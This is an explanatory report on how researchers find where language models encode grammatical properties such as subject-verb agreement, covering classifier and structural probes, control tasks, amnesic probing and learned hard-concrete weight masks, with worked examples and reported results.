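# Finding the parameters that encode linguistic properties in language models

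## What it means for a model to encode a linguistic property

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text. During training, the program predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to improve the predictions. The text isn't labeled to show which words are nouns, which noun is the subject of which verb, or which nouns are plural. Trained models still produce text that usually follows these distinctions, and since the mid-2010s researchers have tried to find out whether the models encode them, and where. A procedure that tests this is usually called a probe.

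"Encode" can mean that an outside observer could work out the property from the model's internal state, or that the model depends on a particular part of itself to get the property right. An experiment can show that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. For example, when a model processes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," an observer might be able to tell from its internal state that the subject is plural, even if the model doesn't use that information to predict "are."

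### Subject-verb agreement and three other tasks

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) proposed giving a model only the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and asking whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It should be plural, because an English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject, which here is "keys". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun that is closer to the verb than the head is and has the opposite number. A model that matched the verb to the most recent noun would choose "is" instead of "are".

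Most sentences are much easier than this. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, a network given only the common nouns, in their original order, still got the number of the verb right about 95% of the time. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes anything syntactic, and most of the evidence has to come from sentences with attractors. A model also can't get every verb right by matching it to the first noun. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) includes sentences in which "bankers" is the subject of the main clause and "officer" is the subject of an embedded one, so the embedded verb must be "smiles".

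*Under the Hood* (2018) divides subject-verb agreement into detecting the number of the noun and the verb, retaining that information across the words in between, and matching each verb with the right noun. "Grammatical number" can therefore refer to two things inside the model. One is the fact that the word "keys" is plural, which a dictionary could supply. The other is the fact that the next verb in the sentence should be plural. A probe can find the first without finding the second.

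Researchers usually test agreement with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and only one of which is grammatical. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 datasets of 1,000 English pairs each, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

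The pairing matters because probability and grammaticality are different things. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why. They treat a sentence *s* as the expression of some message *m*, which the speaker puts into words either correctly (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

P(*s*) = Σ P(*s* | *m*, *g*) · P(*g* | *m*) · P(*m*), summed over all *m* and *g*.

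If speakers make an error with small probability ε, and *K* different errors are possible at each step, then the correct sentence for a message *m* has probability of roughly P(*m*)(1 − ε). A version with one particular error has probability of roughly P(*m*) · ε(1 − ε)/*K*. The ratio of the second probability to the first is ε/*K*, because P(*m*) cancels. Comparing the two sentences therefore isolates the error, provided that both express the same message.

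Without that condition, the comparison can easily mislead. For example, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Some critics have argued that if a model really knows grammar, a single probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect such a threshold, because a grammatical sentence with an odd message can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical sentence with a common one.

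In the running example, both candidates are the same up to the verb, so the test is whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". One such item proves little, and a fair test also needs the reverse case, "The key to the cabinets is". In the Wikipedia sentences, 32% of the subjects were plural, so a model that always predicted a singular verb would be right about two times in three.

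Three more tasks recur in this literature. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, use all of them:

- **Part-of-speech tagging** assigns each word a category such as noun or verb. "Keys" is a noun in the running example and a verb in "she keys in the code".
- **Dependency parsing** finds, for each word, the word on which it depends, and names the relation. In the analysis that Linzen and colleagues draw, an edge with the label *nsubj* (nominal subject) joins "are" directly to "keys" and passes over "cabinet". The usual score is the share of words for which both the partner and the relation are right.
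- **Named entity recognition** marks the stretches of text that name people, organisations, places and the like. The running example contains none.

Unlike agreement, these three can't be read directly from a language model's output, because the model outputs words and has no output for "noun" or "*nsubj*". A researcher has to attach an extra layer, called a classification head, and train it on sentences that people have labelled, which makes it unclear how much of the resulting skill was already in the model. Agreement needs no extra layer because "are" and "is" are already in the model's vocabulary.

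### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The base version of BERT, the Google model used in much of the early probing work, has 768 numbers in each vector and 12 layers.

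A layer does not replace the vector of a token. It adds to it, twice:

*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x*), and then *x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′),

leaving aside a step that keeps the numbers in a convenient range. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers below have added, and it is the only channel through which one layer can affect another.

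Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a score *a*ᵢⱼ for each position *j* it can draw on, and its output is the sum of *a*ᵢⱼ · *x*ⱼ · *W*_V · *W*_O over those positions. *W*_V and *W*_O are matrices of learned numbers that determine what the head copies and in what form. Two other matrices, *W*_Q and *W*_K, determine the scores. In GPT-style models, a head can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. In BERT, it can draw on both sides, so the agreement test for BERT blanks out the verb and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. In both cases, information about "keys" can affect the choice of verb several words later only if attention heads move it there, perhaps in several steps.

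The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix *W*_in, applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to every number in the result, and multiplies again by a matrix *W*_out: MLP(*x*) = *g*(*x* · *W*_in) · *W*_out. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), these blocks contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, including those for "are" and "is".

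Papers differ in how they use the terms "neuron" and "unit". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for the outputs of *g* in the middle of an MLP block, and "unit" for single values elsewhere. In this report, a unit is one coordinate of any activation vector, so neurons are a type of unit.

### Locations in the weights and locations in the activations

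The entries of the matrices are the model's parameters, or weights. Training sets them, and the model then uses the same ones on every input. The vectors that the model computes from each input are its activations, or hidden states, with one for each token at each layer. Changing "keys" to "key" in the running example leaves every weight the same but changes the activations at that word and at the words after it.

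Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of the computer's memory while the program runs. Each weight describes how earlier activations affect later ones. The question "where is grammatical number?" can therefore be answered by locating the activations that hold the result at a given moment or the weights that produce or use it. For example, unit 300 in layer 6, at the last token before the verb, might hold a high value after plural subjects and a low one after singular subjects. The entry in row 300 and column 12 of some *W*_in, however, has the same value whether the subject is "key" or "keys", so it cannot indicate anything about a particular sentence. A researcher can instead say that the weight is necessary or sufficient for the model to compute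 the number.

A model also has far more weights to search than units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) look for units in the residual stream of seven models. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, has 3.2 billion weights but only about 86,000 such units, with 3,072 in each of its 28 layers.

Interventions on activations and weights also differ in scope. A researcher can overwrite an activation at one token of one sentence without affecting any other sentence. Setting a weight to zero changes the computation for every token of every text the model processes, so the researcher has to check for damage on other text. The two kinds of intervention are equivalent in one case. Each neuron adds its value times one row of *W*_out to the residual stream, so setting that row to zero has exactly the same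 effect as setting the neuron to zero on all inputs. No activation corresponds to a single weight in this way.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that grammatical number will line up with any single unit. It may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of them.

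The case for searching the weights anyway is that they are what training changes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes training as gradually etching a network's mechanisms into its parameters, and concludes that one should look for them there. The weights are fixed, but they need not all matter equally for every input, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) belongs to a line of work that explains a network by the parameters it uses on each datapoint. Among the methods that look for linguistic properties, the subnetwork probe of Cao and colleagues searches the weights, while DiffMask (2020) searches input tokens and hidden states.

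### Four claims about one sentence

In the weakest sense, a model encodes a linguistic property if the property is **readable** from its activations. For example, the grammatical number of "The keys to the cabinet" is readable if one can tell from the activations that the subject is plural. This is straightforward to test by fitting a decoder to predict singular or plural from the activations for many sentences, then trying it on sentences it has not seen.

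Decoding a property from a model's activations is easier than it seems. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) notes earlier work showing that, under a weak assumption, the activations contain as much information as the sentence itself. A powerful enough decoder could then recover anything that a reader could recover from the text. *Use and usability* (2026) offers the analogy of an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. Partly for this reason, many researchers insist on simple decoders, as a rough stand-in for what the model's next layer could extract.

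Even if a simple decoder can recover a property from a model's activations, the model may not use that property. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) cites an experiment in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs, which suggests that a property can be decodable without being relevant to the task. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if it does not. However, if grammatical number cannot be extracted from the activations at all, the model cannot be using it.

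A stronger claim is that some subset of the weights is **sufficient**, meaning that when the other weights are set to zero, the remaining subnetwork still assigns "are" the higher probability. The size of the subset matters, since the whole model is trivially sufficient for whatever it does. It also matters which weights were candidates for removal. Cao and colleagues remove weights only from the layers, not from the embedding matrix, so "sufficient" in their case means sufficient with the embeddings intact.

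A subtler worry is that choosing weights is itself a form of learning. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers adapted an image-recognition network to new tasks just by learning which of its weights to switch off. A search for a subnetwork might likewise create an ability that the full model never had. Evidence of sufficiency therefore needs a control, in which researchers run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights and measure how much worse the result is.

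To test whether the model needs that subset, one removes it and keeps all the other weights, which are called the complement. If the subset is necessary, the model should now fail to choose correctly between "are" and "is", and it should fail by a wider margin than after losing the same number of randomly chosen weights. A sufficient subset may not be necessary, because a model could have two separate sets of weights that each compute the number of the subject, and either one would be enough. A necessary subset may also not be sufficient. Without the entry for "keys" in the embedding matrix, the model can't tell what the subject is, but that entry alone computes nothing.

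Necessity is easy to achieve, since setting every weight in the first layer to zero will destroy agreement along with everything else the model can do. The last claim is therefore that the subset is **specific** to number and does little else. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, search for subnetworks that meet both requirements, although they study facts (a café is a kind of restaurant) rather than grammar. Removing the subnetwork should suppress the target facts while preserving other facts and the general ability to predict text. In the running example, removing the subset should make the model waver between "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", but the model should still get tenses right and predict ordinary prose about as well as before.

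How convincing that is depends on what the researcher checked. A model can score well on general text and still have lost the ability to handle a rare construction. Some controls also require the researcher to decide what the property is. Suppose the weights found for subject-verb agreement also help the model choose between "that chair" and "that chairs". One researcher will say that the weights are not specific to subject-verb agreement. Another will say that they are specific to grammatical number, and that this was the property in question all along.

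## Reading a property from activations: classifier probes and the structural probe

Researchers usually test whether a property can be read from a model's activations by training a classifier probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from those activations. To test whether BERT encodes part of speech, for example, they freeze BERT's weights, run the model on sentences whose words people have already tagged, and save the vector it computes for each word at one layer. This produces a list of vectors, each paired with a tag such as "noun".

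The next step is to train the classifier on these pairs. A linear probe computes

p(tag | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *h* is the word's vector, *W* has one row for each tag, *b* holds one constant for each tag, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise

−(1/*N*) Σ log p(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ) + α‖*W*‖²,

where *y*ᵢ is the correct tag of the *i*-th of *N* words. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct tags high probability. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training sentences.

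Some researchers add a hidden layer to the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) uses softmax(*W*₂ · ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂) with 50 hidden units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a probe can detect properties that a linear one misses, but it can also memorise more.

Finally, the researchers test the probe on sentences left out of its training data, and repeat the procedure for every layer. Aduah and Meyer did this for seven models and six languages. For most of the languages, part of speech was hard to read in the early layers, became easier through the middle ones and was easiest in the deeper ones, then became slightly harder at the end.

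### The structural probe

A parse tree is harder to probe for than a tag because it relates all the words of a sentence to each other. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the whole tree in the geometry of the activations. They start from *d*(*i*, *j*), the number of edges on the path between words *i* and *j* in the tree. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is one edge from "are". If "cabinet" attaches to "keys", then "cabinet" is two edges from "are", even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

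The vectors hold much besides syntax, so distances between the raw vectors needn't match the tree. The structural probe therefore multiplies each vector by a learned matrix *B* and takes the squared distance between the results:

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

Training chooses the *B* that minimises the mismatch with the annotated trees,

Σ over sentences *s* of (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |,

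where |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence, so that long sentences don't dominate the total. The square looks odd, but Hewitt (2019), in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, reports that it worked considerably better in practice. It also makes geometric sense. If each edge of the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other steps, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words is exactly the number of edges between them.

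The predicted distances yield a minimum spanning tree, built by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the words are connected. The tree's score, UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), is the share of the annotated edges that it contains. The score is undirected and unlabeled because the distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other, or the type of relation between them. To recover the direction, Hewitt and Manning train a second matrix so that the squared length ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² matches the depth of word *i* in the tree.

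They found suitable matrices for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier network, but not for their baselines, which included word vectors that carry no information about the surrounding sentence. This is good evidence that the probe can't construct trees from vectors that don't encode them. However, a tree can have a high UUAS and still miss an important edge. The fragment "The keys to the cabinet are" has five edges, and a tree that wrongly attaches "are" to "cabinet" but gets the other four right would score 80%, despite missing the one edge that agreement depends on.

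### Whether the probe learns the task itself

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it may pick up a property that the model never encoded. If "table" is always a noun in the training sentences, the probe can tag it correctly just by recognising the word. Nearly any network preserves the identity of its input words, so a probe could score fairly well even on a model that encodes nothing about nouns.

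One check is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) did this with GPT-2. A linear probe got 89.56% of part-of-speech tags right with the trained model and 38.84% with the random one. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.58%, so roughly a third of the probe's gain over guessing did not depend on pretraining the model.

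Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed another check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In their control task, each distinct word in the corpus gets a random tag, with common tags drawn more often, and keeps that tag wherever it appears. "Keys" might be labelled an adjective both in "the keys" and in "she keys in the code". These labels contain no linguistic pattern, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

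Li and colleagues computed it for a linear probe and for an MLP probe with 512 hidden units. They also tried prompting. They added one new output symbol to GPT-2 for each tag, trained a sequence of 200 artificial token vectors to put before the sentence, and read the tag from GPT-2's next-token output, without a separate classifier.

| Method | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity | Real tags, reset GPT-2 (%) |
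|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 |

The MLP probe is more accurate than the linear one by 4.45 points, but it's better at memorising random tags by 20.83, so its selectivity is 16.38 points lower. By this standard, the linear probe gives better evidence about GPT-2 even though its score is worse. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the MLP probe also drew on a mix of all layers and the linear one only on the last.)

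The two checks give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity of the three, yet with the reset model it barely beats guessing, which suggests that it learns the least by itself. To explain this, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the reset model. Accuracy on random tags fell from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP probe and from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting. If control accuracy measured only how well the probe memorises, resetting the model shouldn't have mattered. Presumably pretraining also makes it easier to tell which word a vector belongs to, so the model itself can lower a probe's selectivity. Researchers are therefore better off reporting both checks than relying on selectivity alone.

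Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much data the probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the tags and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. With *K* = 48 possible tags, each one costs log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits if the receiver knows nothing. The sender transmits a first block of *t*₁ tags at this price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, where a tag that the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. At *p* = 0.9, that is only 0.15 bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on, for a total of

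*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(tags in block *i* + 1 | activations in block *i* + 1),

where θᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If the tags are easy to read from the activations, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the code is short. A probe that must memorise random tags word by word pays nearly the full price for much of the corpus, even if it ends up with high accuracy.

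In *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues train many probes of different complexity, rather than picking one, and plot accuracy against complexity. For a linear probe, complexity can be the rank of *W*, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. For other probes, it can be how well they fit shuffled labels. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. If the trained model's frontier is above a reset model's at every level of complexity, the choice of probe can't explain the difference.

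Li and colleagues note that Pimentel and co-authors, in another 2020 paper, argue for always using the most powerful probe available because it reveals the most information. That is right for measuring how much information the activations contain, but researchers usually prefer simple probes because these approximate what a later layer could extract.

### Erasing a property to see whether the model uses it

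None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, test this by erasing the property and checking whether the model gets worse at predicting words. They train a linear classifier for, say, part of speech. The rows of its matrix *W* are the directions it reads, and they remove those directions from every activation:

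*h*′ = *h* − *W*ᵀ(*WW*ᵀ)⁻¹*Wh*.

Other directions may still carry the tags, so they train a new classifier on *h*′, remove its directions, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing. They then put the altered vectors back into the model and run it to predict words. For comparison, they also remove the same number of random directions, since any large deletion does some damage.

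Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probing accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the model's performance fell when they removed the property. Li and colleagues got a similar result in GPT-2 by removing attention heads instead of directions. For each of five linguistic properties, they searched for the heads that mattered most to it, removed them, and measured the loss on ordinary text (higher loss means worse word prediction). Part of speech had the highest probing accuracy, but removing its heads caused only the third-largest increase in loss. Removing the heads for entity type, which ranked second in accuracy, caused the largest increase.

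However, removing the part-of-speech heads did only slightly more harm than removing an equal number of random heads. It raised the loss from 3.42 to 7.21, compared with 6.94 for the random heads, so most of the harm had nothing to do with part of speech. Erasing directions is more precise, but it removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it also removes any other information that lies in the same directions. If the model gets worse, it may have needed that other information instead.

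### Do better trees go with better grammar?

If syntactic probes measure knowledge that models rely on, models from which probes recover more accurate trees should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and one that predicts which word each word depends on. They picked the best layer, applied the probes to the grammatical sentence of every pair in BLiMP, and checked whether the probe's score predicted the share of pairs the model got right.

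Across all of BLiMP, the structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in performance between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). The third probe's score explained none of it. For subject-verb agreement, where a link would be most expected, the structural probe explained under 1%, and the slope was slightly negative. The only significant result was for anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "herself" to the noun they refer to, where the structural probe explained 27%. Even that result is doubtful, because Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between word meanings, and it correlated strongly with a BLiMP task on irregular word forms, to which it should have had no connection.

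They also compared the two measures sentence by sentence on the hardest tests of agreement and of another construction. They recorded whether the probe found the edge that the test depended on, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model passed the pair. The two outcomes matched only 40–60% of the time, about as often as two coin flips would.

A null result across 32 models is limited evidence. If the models' BLiMP scores differ little, there is little variation for a probe to predict, and Agarwal and colleagues give this as the reason for the third probe's failure. The probes could also be at fault, since a model might represent the link between "keys" and "are" accurately but in a form that a structural probe doesn't recover.

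Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, offer evidence for this second explanation. They trained the structural probe on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, along with the Polar Probe, an extension that also recovers the direction and type of each relation. They tested both on 80,000 generated sentences. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject-verb edge, by 0.4 at a distance of three words. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to attach both nouns to the verb.

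Hewitt had shown more encouraging pictures in 2019. In them, the structural probe kept subject and verb close together in BERT-large even as more nouns came between them. But the pictures covered only a handful of sentences, and he left the systematic test to others.

The probe's errors also follow a different pattern from the model's. An attractor with the same number as the subject, such as "cabinets" in "the keys to the cabinets", makes the verb easier for a language model to predict. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that it makes the tree harder for the Polar Probe to recover. They suggest this is partly because most related words in the training data are adjacent, so the probe learns to favour links between neighbouring words. They also found that word predictability made little difference to accuracy. This is evidence for the probes, because one that had learned only common word combinations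 should do worse on unusual ones. Still, a wrong tree from a structural probe is weak evidence that the model represents the sentence's structure incorrectly.

### Syntax that models encode but don't express

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for the opposite case, in which the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it's John. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong. Lu and colleagues wrote 48 such items in English, Chinese and German and gave them to seven models. They compared each model's answers with those of a linear probe on the same items. They also applied each model's output matrix to its intermediate layers to see which name it favoured there.

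In all seven models, the probe did at least as well overall as the intermediate readout, which did at least as well as the final answers. The largest gap was in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small chat model. It answered 25% of the questions about "promise" sentences correctly, while the probe got 90% right.

Lu and colleagues' own controls weaken this apparent evidence for hidden knowledge. All eight German sentences of the "promise" type use the same verb, *versprach*, so a probe can score well by learning that this verb goes with the first noun. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy on "promise" sentences fell by at least 30 points in the six smaller models. The probe held up only in Qwen3-14B Instruct, which usually gives the right answer. There seemed to be a large gap between this model's answers and the probe's when the answer options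 came in a fixed order (58% correct against 100% for the probe), but with both orders averaged the model got 94% and 96% in two formats. A third way of scoring still gave 50%, so some gap may remain. Most of the large gaps therefore come from models whose probes are unreliable, and the gap in the one model with a reliable probe is much smaller than the headline result suggests.

Lu and colleagues also pushed the activations of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction the probe had found, but this corrected none of the 18 "promise" questions the model had got wrong. Replacing whole activations with ones from another sentence did have an effect, which was greatest ten layers above the layer where the probe worked best. So at least in this model, the probe's direction is probably not one the model uses to answer the questions.

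Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, make a better case that activations can hold more information about grammar than the output shows. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five consecutive words. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to separate the originals from the damaged copies. They tested it on real grammatical judgments from BLiMP and two other English collections, which were not in the training data and contain few errors that look like shuffled text.

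In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which is consistent with it tracking grammar rather than meaning. Its scores correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP, at 0.23 to 0.31.

The English probe also carried over to other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. But on Dutch minimal pairs, probability beat the probe in all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that probability is a fair test of grammar when the two sentences share a message, and a poor one otherwise. Wang and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their result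 supports the claim that acceptability can be read from them, but leaves open whether the model uses this information when it chooses words.

### From activations to weights

Wang and colleagues also asked how many units the probe needs. They trained it with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, then trained new probes on the remaining units. About 10 units, or 0.01% of the total, were enough for good results on BLiMP. But randomly chosen sets of units also did surprisingly well, and the advantage of the selected units shrank as the sets grew. If many different small sets of units reveal grammaticality, finding one of them doesn't establish where the model encodes it.

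Even a precise location in the activations wouldn't identify the weights that put the information there. The matrices *W* and *B* are part of the probe, and training them doesn't change the model's weights. Since the residual stream is a running total, a probe that reads grammatical number at layer 6 doesn't show which of the layers up to that point supplied it. Comparing neighbouring layers helps a little. If accuracy jumps between layers 5 and 6, layer 6 probably did something relevant, although it may only have rearranged information that was already there but that the probe couldn't read. Even a single layer of base BERT has about 7 million weights. To find out which of them the model needs to compute the number of "keys", a researcher has to change the weights and see what happens to the result.

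## How a mask is learned by gradient descent

Testing weights one at a time can miss ones that matter, because if two weights do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing. The search therefore has to cover sets of weights. A mask *m* describes such a set by assigning each weight a 1 if it stays as it is or a 0 if it becomes zero. A model with *d* weights has 2^*d* possible masks. For the roughly 7 million weights in one layer of base BERT, the number of possible masks has about 2.1 million digits.

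Gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the model in the first place, copes with millions of numbers at once. It calculates how the loss (a measure of the model's error) would change if each number rose slightly, then moves every number in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the aim is to minimise

*L*(φ ⊙ *m*) + λ Σ *m*ᵢ,

where φ stands for the model's frozen weights, ⊙ multiplies each weight by its mask value, *L* is the average loss on the linguistic task, and λ is the price of keeping a weight. The second term is an L₀ penalty, which counts the non-zero values. Unlike the penalty on large weights in a linear probe, it charges the same for a large weight as for a small one.

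Gradient descent can't minimise this directly, because each mask value must be 0 or 1 and can't change by a small amount. Giving each weight a real-valued score *s* and keeping the weight when *s* is positive doesn't help, because a small change in *s* almost never changes the mask, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. The usual solution is to let the mask values vary smoothly between 0 and 1 during training and convert them to 0s and 1s at the end.

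### The hard concrete distribution

In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) randomized the choice of which weights to keep, making it smooth enough to learn by gradient descent. They wanted to shrink image classifiers, and trained the masks and weights together. Cao and colleagues used the same kind of mask on BERT but froze its weights, training only the masks and a classification head.

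Each weight gets a learned number θ, called its location. At every training step, the program draws a mask value *Z* for the weight as follows:

1. Draw random noise *U*, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute *S* = σ((log(*U*/(1 − *U*)) + θ)/β), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is the sigmoid function and β is a constant called the temperature.
3. Stretch the result from the interval (0, 1) to the interval (−0.1, 1.1): *S*′ = 1.2*S* − 0.1.
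4. Clamp it back: *Z* = min(1, max(0, *S*′)).

*S* follows the concrete distribution. It comes close to 0 and 1, especially at low temperatures, but never reaches either. After stretching and clamping, any *S* below 1/12 gives a mask value of exactly 0, and any *S* above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The mask value then follows the hard concrete distribution.

The noise *U* doesn't depend on θ, so the program can hold it fixed and calculate how *Z* changes with θ. If *Z* is between 0 and 1, its slope with respect to θ is 1.2 · *S*(1 − *S*)/β. Multiplying this slope by the weight and by the slope of the loss with respect to the masked weight gives the gradient for θ. If clamping has set *Z* to 0 or 1, the slope of *Z* is zero, and the loss doesn't affect θ at that step.

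The penalty also needs a smooth form. Instead of counting non-zero mask values, Louizos and colleagues add up the probabilities that they are non-zero. *Z* is positive exactly when *S* is above 1/12, and rearranging the formula for *S* gives

P(*Z* > 0) = σ(θ − β log(0.1/1.1)).

Cao and colleagues average this probability over all the masks and multiply it by λ to get the penalty. The penalty depends on θ but not on the noise, so it keeps pushing θ down even at steps where the loss has no effect.

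### One mask value by hand

This example uses Louizos and colleagues' temperature of 2/3, a location of 0 and noise of 0.3. The noise gives log(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.847. Dividing by 2/3 gives −1.271, and the sigmoid of that is 0.219. Stretching gives 1.2 × 0.219 − 0.1 ≈ 0.163, which clamping doesn't change because it is between 0 and 1. At this training step, the model uses the weight at about 16% of its normal size. The probability of a non-zero mask value is σ(0 + 1.599) ≈ 0.83.

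The table shows the same calculation for other locations. After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute 1.2σ(θ) − 0.1, clamped as before. The last column gives this value.

| Location θ | Mask value at noise 0.3 | Probability of a non-zero value | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
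| −4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the location θ is −2, noise of 0.3 removes the weight completely, but noise of 0.9 gives a mask value of 0.59. If keeping the weight lowers the loss, the gradient from steps where it is partly present raises θ again. Otherwise, only the penalty acts consistently on θ, which keeps falling until the weight is almost always absent.

### Why a mask should end up binary

A mask value of 0.16 replaces a weight with a smaller one that the trained model never had, rather than keeping or removing it. Suppose a unit adds two signals, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, with a weight of 0.5 on the signal from the subject and 0.8 on the signal from the nearest noun. After "The keys to the cabinet", the unit computes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which wrongly indicates a singular subject. A mask value of 0.5 on the larger weight changes this to 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, which correctly indicates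 a plural one. The search would then have repaired the model instead of finding parameters that already encode the subject's number.

For this reason, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, allow only mask values of 0 and 1. The hard concrete distribution doesn't guarantee this by itself. As the table shows, the value after training is exactly 0 when θ is below about −2.4 and exactly 1 when θ is above about 2.4. In between, it is a fraction and needs rounding.

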